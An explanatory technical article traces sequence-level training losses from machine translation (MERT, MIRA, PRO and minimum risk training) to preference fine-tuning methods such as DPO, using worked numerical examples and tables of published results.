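# Sequence-level losses from machine translation and their return in preference fine-tuning

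## What is a sequence-level loss, and what does preference fine-tuning share with it?

Machine translation systems and chat assistants both produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them by adjusting the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what they want. A token-level loss adds up a term for each token of a given target text. A sequence-level loss combines the model's scores for complete texts with the quality of those texts. Translation researchers used sequence-level losses from 2003, first in minimum error rate training (MERT) and later in methods such as pairwise ranking optimization (PRO). From 2022, researchers who fine-tune language models on preferences, meaning records of which of two answers people liked better, adopted very similar formulas. The best known of these is direct preference optimization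 (DPO).

### The probability of a whole text

An autoregressive model computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next, given the input and the tokens already written. The product of these numbers is the probability of the complete text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, write it for a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to an input $x$ as

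$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid y, x)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and "end" for a marker that closes the text. Take the German sentence "Der Zug fährt morgen um neun ab" and the English "the train leaves at nine tomorrow". If a model gives the six words and the end marker probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, the whole translation has probability 0.073. Its log-probability, the sum of the seven logarithms, is −2.61. Every further token can only lower this sum, so long texts tend to have lower probabilities than short ones.

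The usual token-level loss is the negative log-likelihood of a human-written target $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x).$$

This loss takes little compute to calculate, because the target is already there and the model does not have to generate anything. But it does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. In the example, "leaves" has probability 0.3 and contributes 1.20 to the loss, whether the other 0.7 is on "departs", which is harmless, or on "explodes". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, criticized maximum likelihood for this in summarization, where it treats an invented fact and a slightly different choice of synonym alike. They added that it rewards the model for imitating the poor examples in its training data.

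*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two further gaps. The first, which the paper called exposure bias, is that the model always receives the correct earlier words during training but receives its own when it generates, so one bad word can lead it into contexts that never occurred in training. Mixing the model's own words into the training input helps only partly. Suppose the target is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The next target word is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice. The second gap is that researchers judge translations with a metric computed on the whole output, but token-level training does not optimize that metric.

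### BLEU, cost and the candidate set

For most of the period that metric was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced. It measures how closely a machine translation matches one or more human translations, the reference translations:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big).$$

Here $p_n$ is the n-gram precision, the share of the output's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the reference translation. Each distinct run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference translation, so if "the" occurs there twice, an output of seven "the"s has a unigram precision of 2/7. BP is the brevity penalty, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference translation. "The train leaves at nine" has perfect precision against the six-word reference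 translation above, but it is one word short, so the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU to 0.82.

Papineni's group designed BLEU for whole test sets. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), they reported that its scores for Chinese-to-English translation had a correlation of 0.99 with the judgments of English speakers who knew no Chinese. That figure came from five sets of translations, two of them human, of the same 50 sentences. Training needs a score for each sentence, and BLEU is much less reliable at that level. A short sentence often has no matching run of four words, which makes its BLEU score zero. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) notes that the sentence-level version therefore needs smoothing.

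"The train departs at nine tomorrow" is a correct translation of the German sentence, while "The train leaves at ten tomorrow" would make a passenger miss the train. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) smooths BLEU by starting the counts for all sequences longer than one word at one. With this smoothing, the correct translation gets a BLEU of 0.49 and the wrong one gets 0.64. The wrong one scores higher because its only error is near the end, which leaves longer runs of matching words. With the default smoothing in the standard sacreBLEU software, which *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes, the scores are 0.38 and 0.54, so the wrong translation still scores higher.

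BLEU has no useful gradient either, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every word of the output, and therefore BLEU, unchanged. Sequence-level losses avoid this problem by using the metric only to label finished outputs and taking the gradient through the model's scores. Describing these losses requires a few more terms, which Edunov and colleagues set out for neural translation.

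The cost of an output measures how bad it is, for example as one minus its sentence-level BLEU. The score is the number the model assigns to the output. In older systems this is a weighted sum of features, and in neural ones it is a log-probability or something close to it, often divided by the number of tokens. Ideally, a loss would cover every possible output, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{80}$ strings of twenty words. Researchers therefore compute it over a candidate set, a small group of outputs for one input. Edunov and colleagues generally used 16 candidates. They generated them either by beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial outputs at each step and ends with a k-best list, or by random sampling from the model. The candidate with the lowest cost can serve as a pseudo-reference, a target used in place of the human translation.

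### Three curves

Many of these losses come down to a single number for each pair of outputs: $d$, the score of the better output minus the score of the worse one. If $d$ is negative, the model has the pair in the wrong order. Counting wrongly ordered pairs would give a step function with no slope to follow, and so researchers replace the step with a curve. Three recur:

$$\text{hinge: } \max(0,\, 1-d) \qquad \text{logistic: } \log(1+e^{-d}) \qquad \text{squared: } (d-1)^2$$

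| Difference in score, $d$ | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |

All three curves slope downward at zero, so each loss pushes a tied pair toward the correct order. They differ once the order is right. The hinge is flat from $d = 1$ onward, so a pair that has reached that point no longer affects training. The logistic curve flattens, but its slope never reaches zero, so it always pushes the scores slightly further apart. The squared curve turns upward, which pulls the scores back together when they are too far apart.

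The 1 in the hinge is a margin, the amount by which the better output's score has to exceed the worse one's for the loss to be zero. The margin can vary between pairs. In the max-margin loss that Edunov and colleagues tested, it is the difference between the two outputs' costs, so the gap in scores has to be larger when one output is much worse than the other.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, drew the same curves for preference fine-tuning. They treat the task as binary classification, deciding which of two responses is better, and match the logistic curve to DPO, the hinge to sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) and the squared curve to identity preference optimization (IPO). They also warn that, as in ordinary classification, the logistic loss keeps falling as the differences grow toward infinity when the model can order every training pair correctly.

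### Preference pairs and the reward model

A chat prompt has too many good answers for any one to serve as the reference, the way a reference translation does, but people can compare two answers fairly easily. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The judgments were noisy. Hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

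The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, with $r$ the item's reward, gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. For that reason, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had to set a zero point by shifting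 the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. Its developers fit it by maximum likelihood on the comparisons, which means minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Since $-\log\sigma(d) = \log(1+e^{-d})$, this is the logistic curve again, with rewards as the scores.

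In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores new outputs while a second model learns to produce outputs with high scores. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model at least five times as large trained on likelihood alone. Some of that gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced their advantage by about five percentage points. The RLHF model was also trained on comparisons that the other model was not, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the loss.

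### From the reward model to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the usual RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, which this literature calls the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The loss follows from this objective in three steps.

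1. Find the optimal policy. It is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalizer, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. It becomes $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In words, the best policy starts from the reference model and tilts it toward high rewards: a response whose reward is higher by $\beta$ gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative odds. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it runs over every possible text.

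2. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

3. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt counts there, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so the normalizer cancels. Now put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\Delta(y)$ for the change in a response's log-probability since the start:

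$$\Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Maximum likelihood on the preference pairs then gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

At the first training step the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The gradient then raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. It gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model orders it. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the language model could degenerate.

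The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it describes the minimum of the loss, which a training run on a finite set of pairs may not reach. Tang and colleagues also show that DPO's constraint on the model, which is computed only on the responses in the data, generally differs from the KL term in the objective it was derived from. Developers still use DPO despite these limitations. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. In the November 2026 version of his book, he still recommends that most practitioners start with such methods, although he judges that reinforcement learning gives slightly better results.

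### The common template

Both families of methods choose candidate outputs for an input, have a person or an automated method judge them, and apply a loss to the differences in score. The table shows these steps for the train example and a made-up chat pair, using invented model scores and $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Translation pair | Chat pair |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Der Zug fährt morgen um neun ab" | A question about how long to boil an egg |
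| Better output, according to the judge | "The train leaves at ten tomorrow" | "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" |
| Worse output | "The train departs at nine tomorrow" | "It depends on how you like your eggs" |
| Judge | Sentence-level BLEU, giving costs of 0.36 and 0.51 | A person who reads both answers |
| Scores | Average per token: −0.9 and −0.7 | β times the change in log-probability from the reference model: 0.2 and −0.1 |
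| Difference in score | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss | Hinge with a margin of 0.15: 0.35 | Logistic: 0.55 |

The rankings come from different sources, and this matters in the translation pair. BLEU ranks the translation with the wrong departure time first, so the loss of 0.35 will push the model toward it. A bilingual reader would have ranked the other translation first. Stiennon and colleagues measured a similar gap in summarization. Their reward model predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE, a word-overlap metric related to BLEU, and training on the reward model gave summaries that people liked better. Since then, the distinction between human and automatic judgment has become less clear, because a strong language model now does the ranking in most of the popular preference datasets that Lambert describes.

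The other difference is the reference model. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer about eggs has risen from −32 to −30 during training, while that of the dispreferred answer has fallen from −24 to −25. DPO scores each answer by its change from the reference model, here +2 and −1, so it treats the pair as correctly ordered. A loss on the plain log-probabilities, with no reference model, would still score the preferred answer 5 lower. The translation losses that Edunov and colleagues tested use plain scores of this kind, and so do some newer preference methods, such as SimPO (simple preference optimization), which averages the log-probability over the tokens.

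## How did statistical machine translation learn from whole translations?

Before neural networks, statistical translation systems built each sentence from translations of short phrases, which they took from a large table. Developers made the table from as many as tens of millions of translated sentences, mostly by counting how often two phrases corresponded. The system scored each translation with a weighted sum of a few features. Sequence-level training came after the table was built and set only the weights in that sum, usually fewer than twenty.

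### A weighted sum of features

Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, treated every source of knowledge about a translation as a feature, a number that depends on the source sentence $f$ and the candidate translation $e$. With features $h_1, \dots, h_M$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$, the score is

$$s(e) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m h_m(e,f) = w \cdot h(e,f).$$

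Researchers call this a log-linear model, because exponentiating the scores and dividing by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. The usual features, surveyed by Neubig and Watanabe (2016) in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, include the logarithms of the phrase translation probabilities in both directions and the log-probability of the output under an n-gram language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the few words before it. That model gives longer sentences lower probabilities, so developers compensate with a feature that counts the words. Phrase-based systems also have features that measure how far phrases move out of their original order.

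The decoder is the part of the system that searches for the candidate translation with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects its choice, so doubling all the weights, or adding the same number to every candidate's score, leaves the output unchanged.

Developers choose the weights on a tuning set of about a thousand sentences, separate from the text used to build the phrase table. Neubig and Watanabe explain that the table contains long phrases memorized from that text, so weights tuned on the same text would favor memorized phrases that rarely occur in new sentences.

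At first, researchers set the weights by maximum likelihood, which does not optimize the metric. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed optimizing the metric directly.

### MERT and its line search

Minimum error rate training (MERT) looks for the weights whose top-scoring translations have the lowest total cost on the tuning set:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i} \text{cost}\big(\hat{e}_i(w)\big), \qquad \hat{e}_i(w) = \arg\max_{e \in C_i}\, w \cdot h(e, f_i),$$

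where $C_i$ is the candidate set for sentence $i$. MERT works without a gradient. It changes the weights along one direction at a time and computes exactly what happens to the cost along the whole line.

This is possible because the score is linear. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, explain the geometry. If the weights move from $w$ to $w + t\,d$, where $d$ is the direction and $t$ the distance, the score of a candidate becomes

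$$(w + t\,d)\cdot h(e,f) = \underbrace{w \cdot h(e,f)}_{\text{intercept}} + t\,\underbrace{d \cdot h(e,f)}_{\text{slope}}.$$

Each candidate's score, plotted against $t$, is therefore a straight line. At any $t$, the decoder picks the candidate whose line is highest. The highest segments form the upper envelope, and the choice changes only at its corners. The loss is therefore a step function of $t$ that is constant between corners, and a program can list all its steps.

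Hopkins and May (2011) give a small example in *Tuning as Ranking* that can be worked by hand. It has two French sentences with three candidate translations each, two features, and weights of −2 and 1. Each candidate has a quality between 0 and 1, which they call its gold score. The last column below gives each candidate's model score when the second weight changes from 1 to $1 + t$.

| Source sentence | Candidate | Features | Gold score | Score |
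|---|---|---|---|---|
| il ne va pas | he goes not | 2, 4 | 0.28 | 4t |
| il ne va pas | he does not go | 3, 8 | 0.42 | 2 + 8t |
| il ne va pas | she not go | 6, 1 | 0.12 | −11 + t |
| je ne vais pas | I go not | −3, −3 | 0.15 | 3 − 3t |
| je ne vais pas | we do not go | 1, −5 | 0.18 | −7 − 5t |
| je ne vais pas | I do not go | −5, −3 | 0.34 | 7 − 3t |

For large $t$, "he does not go" wins the first sentence, because its line is the steepest. Moving left, it loses to "he goes not" at $t = -0.5$, where $2 + 8t = 4t$. That candidate loses to "she not go" at $t = -11/3$, or about −3.67. In the second sentence "I do not go" stays on top until $t = -7$, and to the left of that point "we do not go" wins. "I go not" never wins, because its line runs parallel to that of "I do not go" and four points lower. Putting the corners of both sentences on one axis gives four ranges:

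| Range of t | First sentence | Second sentence | Sum of gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −0.5 | he does not go | I do not go | 0.76 |
| −3.67 to −0.5 | he goes not | I do not go | 0.62 |
| −7 to −3.67 | she not go | I do not go | 0.46 |
| Below −7 | she not go | we do not go | 0.30 |

The original weights, at $t = 0$, are already in the best range. But suppose the search starts at $t = -5$, where the second weight is −4. A small step in either direction changes nothing, so a gradient method has no slope to follow. The line search compares all four ranges and can move directly to the best one.

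This example uses sums of sentence scores in place of corpus BLEU, which is not such a sum. MERT can still optimize corpus BLEU exactly along the line, because BLEU depends on lengths and on counts of matching n-grams and all n-grams, which do add up across sentences. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) describes how the program adds up the counts for each range of $t$ and then computes the metric from the totals. PRO and other methods that need a quality value for each sentence have to use an approximation.

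### Growing the candidate sets

A line search needs candidates, and the candidates depend on the weights. MERT therefore alternates between decoding and searching:

1. Decode the tuning sentences with the current weights and save a k-best list for each. Hopkins and May used lists of 1,500 translations.
2. Merge the new lists with those from earlier rounds.
3. Run line searches in one direction after another until none of them improves the metric. Do this from several starting points, since each run may end in a different local optimum, and keep the best result. Hopkins and May started once from the previous round's weights and 19 times from random ones.
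4. Go back to step 1 with the new weights, and stop when decoding adds no new candidates.

Step 2 merges the k-best lists because each one contains only a tiny fraction of the possible translations. Weights that look excellent on one list may give a high score to a terrible translation outside it. The next round of decoding will find that translation and add it to the candidate set, and the next search will have to rank it lower. Keeping the old lists prevents the weights from returning to a mistake that an earlier round exposed. Merging is therefore an early remedy for stale candidates.

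Macherey and colleagues replaced the lists with lattices, graphs in which many translations share their common parts. A lattice can hold several orders of magnitude more translations than a list, but they proved that its upper envelope has at most as many segments as the lattice has edges, so the exact line search remains practical. In their experiments, this made training considerably faster and improved BLEU moderately.

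MERT became the standard method within a few years. Hopkins and May counted 15 papers at the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that used MERT to tune a translation system, and one that used its main competitor. But repeated runs on the same data could produce different weights and test scores. According to *Parameter Tuning*, an online overview of this research, Clark and colleagues recommended in 2011 that researchers run MERT three times and report the run with the median test score.

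The number of features MERT could tune was a more serious limit. Chiang, Marton and Resnik (2008), in *Online Large-Margin Training of Syntactic and Structural Translation Features*, mention folk estimates that MERT could reliably set between 15 and 30 weights. Marton and Resnik had run into this limit when they added features that measured how well a translation respected the grammar of the source sentence. They could not tune them all together, so they ran MERT many times on different combinations.

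### MIRA: a margin as large as the difference in cost

The competing method was the margin infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA), a general learning method by Crammer and Singer. MIRA is an online algorithm, meaning it updates the weights after every sentence or small batch instead of after a pass through the whole tuning set. *Online Large-Margin Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Watanabe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) used it to tune millions of weights on 663 sentences.

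For one sentence, let $e^*$ be a good translation from the candidate set and $\ell(e)$ the amount by which the cost of another candidate $e$ exceeds that of $e^*$. In the version by Chiang and colleagues, the new weights $w'$ minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert w' - w \rVert^2 + C \max_{e}\Big(\ell(e) - w'\cdot\big[h(e^*,f) - h(e,f)\big]\Big).$$

The first term keeps the new weights close to the old ones, so that a single sentence cannot undo what the algorithm has learned from the others. The second term is a hinge loss whose margin is the difference in cost. The constant $C$, which Chiang and colleagues set to 0.01, limits the size of each step.

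Choosing $e^*$ was difficult. The obvious target is the reference translation, but often the system cannot produce it, for instance because it contains a word missing from the phrase table. Even when the system can produce it, training toward it may be harmful. Chiang (2012), in *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models*, gives an Arabic sentence about a man who choked on a pretzel. Word for word, it says that a piece of a salted biscuit, a "pretzel", blocked his throat. The reference reads "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat." This is accurate, but the parts of the sentence have changed roles. To reproduce it, a system might have to use faulty phrase pairs, such as one that translates the Arabic for "blocked a piece of" as "a pretzel". Training toward the reference would then raise the scores of those pairs.

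One alternative is to use a pseudo-reference from the k-best list. The longer the list, however, the more likely it is to contain high-BLEU translations built from bad phrase pairs. Chiang and colleagues therefore chose a target that does well on both the metric and the model's own score. They also searched deliberately for the candidate that breaks the margin most badly. In the later paper Chiang calls these the hope and fear translations, terms that he credits to Kevin Knight:

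$$e_{\text{hope}} = \arg\max_e \big(s(e) - \text{cost}(e)\big), \qquad e_{\text{fear}} = \arg\max_e \big(s(e) + \text{cost}(e)\big).$$

The first French sentence shows how the hope and fear translations work. Suppose the weights are −2 and 0, so the decoder wrongly picks "he goes not". The gold scores have to be on a scale similar to the model's scores, which is partly why Chiang and colleagues rescaled BLEU. Here, multiplying the gold scores by 100 is enough. Since cost is 100 minus quality, the hope translation has the highest model score plus quality, and the fear translation has the highest model score minus quality.

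| Candidate | Quality | Score | Score plus quality | Score minus quality | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he goes not | 28 | −4 | 24 | −32 | 5.1 |
| he does not go | 42 | −6 | 36 | −48 | 13.4 |
| she not go | 12 | −12 | 0 | −24 | −16.6 |

The hope translation is "he does not go" and the fear translation is "she not go". They differ by 30 points in quality but only 6 in score, so the margin is 24 short. For a single pair, Watanabe and colleagues give a closed-form update that adds a multiple of the difference between the two feature vectors, here (−3, 7), to the weights. The multiple is the shortfall divided by the squared length of that vector, 24/58 or about 0.41, as long as this does not exceed the limit $C$. If $C$ allows the full step, the new weights are −3.24 and 2.90. The two scores are now 30 apart, and "he does not go" has the highest score of the three.

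When Chiang and colleagues kept the hope translations as targets but removed the fear translations, which served as extra negative examples, training failed. The system produced very long translations, and the algorithm could not find weights that shortened them. Training worked without fear translations when the target was the highest-BLEU candidate on the k-best list, but BLEU on the development data was 0.5 points lower than with the full method.

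### What more features gained

Watanabe and colleagues compared a MERT system with few features to a MIRA system with nearly 14 million, most of which recorded whether a particular pair of words occurred in the source sentence and its translation. On the tuning set, MIRA raised BLEU from 46.5 to 52.9. On two Arabic-English test sets the gains were much smaller, from 49.3 to 49.8 and from 47.0 to 48.4. This gap is a sign of overfitting, and it became far worse when they added features for the first and last four letters of words without the other normalizations. BLEU on the tuning set then reached 63.9, but scores on both test sets were close to those of the MERT system.

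Chiang and colleagues used fewer features and obtained a clearer improvement. Their MERT system with 12 features scored 44.6 BLEU on Arabic-English test data. MIRA scored 45.3 with the same features and 47.2 with 56. MERT gained little from the finer syntactic features, reaching 44.8 with 34 weights, while MIRA reached 46.4. Length may explain some of MIRA's lead with the 12 basic features. Chiang and colleagues note that MIRA produced longer translations, which suited the newsgroup half of the test data, where the reference translations were also relatively long. On the newswire half, MIRA with 12 features scored slightly lower than MERT.

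The 2012 paper separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the number of features more cleanly. With 13 features, MERT scored 45.2 BLEU on the test set and MIRA 44.9, which was not a statistically significant difference. Chiang then added between 10,000 and 20,000 features for individual words and word pairs. With these, MIRA reached 47.3, and a variant that adapts the step size for each weight reached 47.6. In those runs, the processors sent each other the candidate translations they had found. When 20 processors instead trained separately and periodically averaged their weights, MIRA reached only 45.9 with the same features. So the margin loss made large feature sets usable, but more than half of MIRA's gain over MERT depended on how Chiang ran it in parallel.

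### PRO: ranking as classification

MIRA was harder to build than MERT, and few groups adopted it. Hopkins and May wanted a method that could handle as many features as MIRA but could be added to an existing MERT system within hours. Their pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) replaces only MERT's line search and keeps its decoding and merging of k-best lists.

MERT considers only which candidate comes first. PRO tries to put all the candidates in the right order. If candidate $e$ is better than candidate $e'$, its score should be higher, and for a linear model that means

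$$w \cdot \big[h(e,f) - h(e',f)\big] > 0.$$

A linear classifier has to satisfy the same condition when it sorts points into two classes. Each pair of translations becomes one point, the difference between their feature vectors, labeled "positive" if the better translation comes first. Standard software can then find the weights.

There are too many pairs to use them all. With thousands of sentences and thousands of candidates for each, the total runs into the billions. Hopkins and May therefore sample them separately for each source sentence:

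1. Draw 5,000 pairs of candidates at random.
2. Compare the two members of each pair by sentence-level BLEU, and drop the pair if they are less than 0.05 apart.
3. Keep the 50 pairs with the largest differences.
4. For each of these, add the difference between the feature vectors as a positive example, and the same vector with its signs reversed as a negative one.
5. Train a binary classifier on the examples from all the sentences.
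6. Move the weights one tenth of the way from their old values to the classifier's, then decode again.

The French example has six pairs. The gold scores of "we do not go" and "I go not" differ by only 0.03, so PRO drops that pair in step 2. The other five pairs, written with the better candidate first, give the difference vectors (1, 4), (−3, 7), (−4, 3), (−2, 0) and (−6, 2). With the original weights of −2 and 1, the score differences are 2, 13, 11, 4 and 14. All are positive, so the model orders these five pairs correctly and gets only the dropped pair wrong.

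Hopkins and May preferred wide differences because they wanted to separate good translations from bad ones rather than rank translations of similar quality. They found the sampling numbers by trial and error on one Urdu-English system and kept them for every experiment. The sampling and the use of sentence-level BLEU later proved to have side effects on translation length.

PRO and MIRA both learn from differences between feature vectors. MIRA uses the size of the quality gap to set the margin, while PRO uses it only to select pairs, so its classifier treats a pair that is 0.06 apart the same as one that is 0.60 apart. PRO also doesn't need a target translation, because every candidate can be the better member of one pair and the worse member of another.

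Hopkins and May obtained their main results with MegaM, a classifier that fits a logistic regression, so the loss for each pair was the logistic loss that DPO later used. Their results were similar with a support vector machine, which usually uses the hinge loss. For this task, reducing the problem to pairs seems to have mattered more than the exact shape of the loss.

### The comparison of MERT, MIRA and PRO

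Hopkins and May first tested the two optimizers on artificial data. They chose a "gold" set of weights for each optimizer to recover and generated 500 imaginary sentences with 100 candidates each. Every feature was a random number between 0 and 500, and the gold weights determined how good each candidate was. Hopkins and May measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, and they varied the number of features from 10 to 1,000.

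MERT's similarity to the gold weights fell quickly as the number of features grew, even with 20 random starting points, while PRO recovered the weights almost perfectly throughout. When Hopkins and May added heavy random noise to the features, PRO also got worse with many features but stayed far ahead of MERT. Without the noise, the test was easier than real translation in one important respect, since some setting of the weights ordered every candidate correctly. MERT's failure to find such a setting is therefore more telling.

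The real tests used a phrase-based and a syntax-based system, tuned on three language pairs. The basic versions had 15 and 19 features, and the extended versions had between 277 and 6,333. The table shows BLEU on the test sets.

| System | Languages | MERT, basic | MIRA, basic | PRO, basic | MIRA, extended | PRO, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | Urdu-English | 17.7 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
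| Phrase-based | Arabic-English | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 41.9 |
| Phrase-based | Chinese-English | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| Syntax-based | Urdu-English | 21.4 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Syntax-based | Arabic-English | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Syntax-based | Chinese-English | 22.7 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 23.5 |

With the basic features, the three methods are mostly within half a BLEU point of one another. The largest gap is in the syntax-based Urdu system, where MERT trails by almost a point. PRO and MIRA are also close with the extended features, although Hopkins and May used a simplified MIRA, which took the 30 highest-scoring candidates instead of searching for hope and fear translations. In Chinese-English tests they cite, this simplification lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU, which is as large as PRO's lead over MIRA on that language pair.

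PRO was more stable than MERT. Over five runs of the basic phrase-based Urdu system, the standard deviation of test BLEU was 0.05 for PRO and 0.13 for MERT. With the sampling described above, PRO's optimization step was also two to three times as fast as the line search.

MERT has no entries in the extended columns because it never produced a usable system with those features. It chose poor weights, the decoder used them to produce poor k-best lists, and the next search had only these lists to add to its candidates. BLEU stayed near zero in every round. MERT had still worked with 34 features in the experiments by Chiang and colleagues, so the two sets of results place its limit between 34 and 277 features, though the systems and data were different.

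Hopkins and May asked readers not to compare the basic and extended systems, because they were studying the tuning method, not the features. Still, the comparison shows how much tuning thousands of weights helped. With PRO, the extra features raised test-set BLEU by at most 1.3 points, and the largest gain came from a system with only 352 features. Extending the phrase-based Urdu system to 2,250 features raised its BLEU from 20.4 to 21.6 on the tuning set but lowered it from 18.2 to 18.1 on the test set.

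## What does minimum risk training optimize, and does it do so?

MERT evaluates a set of weights by the cost of each sentence's top-scoring candidate, so its loss changes in steps. Minimum risk training (MRT) replaces that cost with the average cost of all the candidates, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. This average is the expected risk:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\text{cost}(y),$$

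where $S$ is the candidate set and the probabilities of the candidates add up to one.

Suppose a sentence has three candidates. A has probability 0.5 and cost 0.6, B has probability 0.3 and cost 0.2, and C has probability 0.2 and cost 0.9. The risk is 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.54. MERT's loss is 0.6, because it counts only the top candidate, A. Moving a little probability from A to B lowers the risk but leaves MERT's loss unchanged, because A is still on top. The risk therefore has a useful gradient. A margin loss instead uses the cost to set how far apart two scores should be.

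### Annealing in log-linear systems

Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models*, trained phrase-based translation systems on this loss. Och had already tried a smoothed loss in 2003 and found that it gave almost the same results as the unsmoothed one. The risk is smooth but can still have many local minima, and Smith and Eisner tried to avoid these by changing the loss gradually during training. They raised each candidate's probability to a power $\gamma$ and renormalized. For the three candidates above, this gives:

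| $\gamma$ | A | B | C | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.567 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.537 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |

When $\gamma$ is zero, every candidate counts equally whatever the feature weights are, so the loss is flat. As $\gamma$ grows, the loss approaches MERT's step function. Starting with a small $\gamma$ lets the optimizer move past local minima that appear only at larger values.

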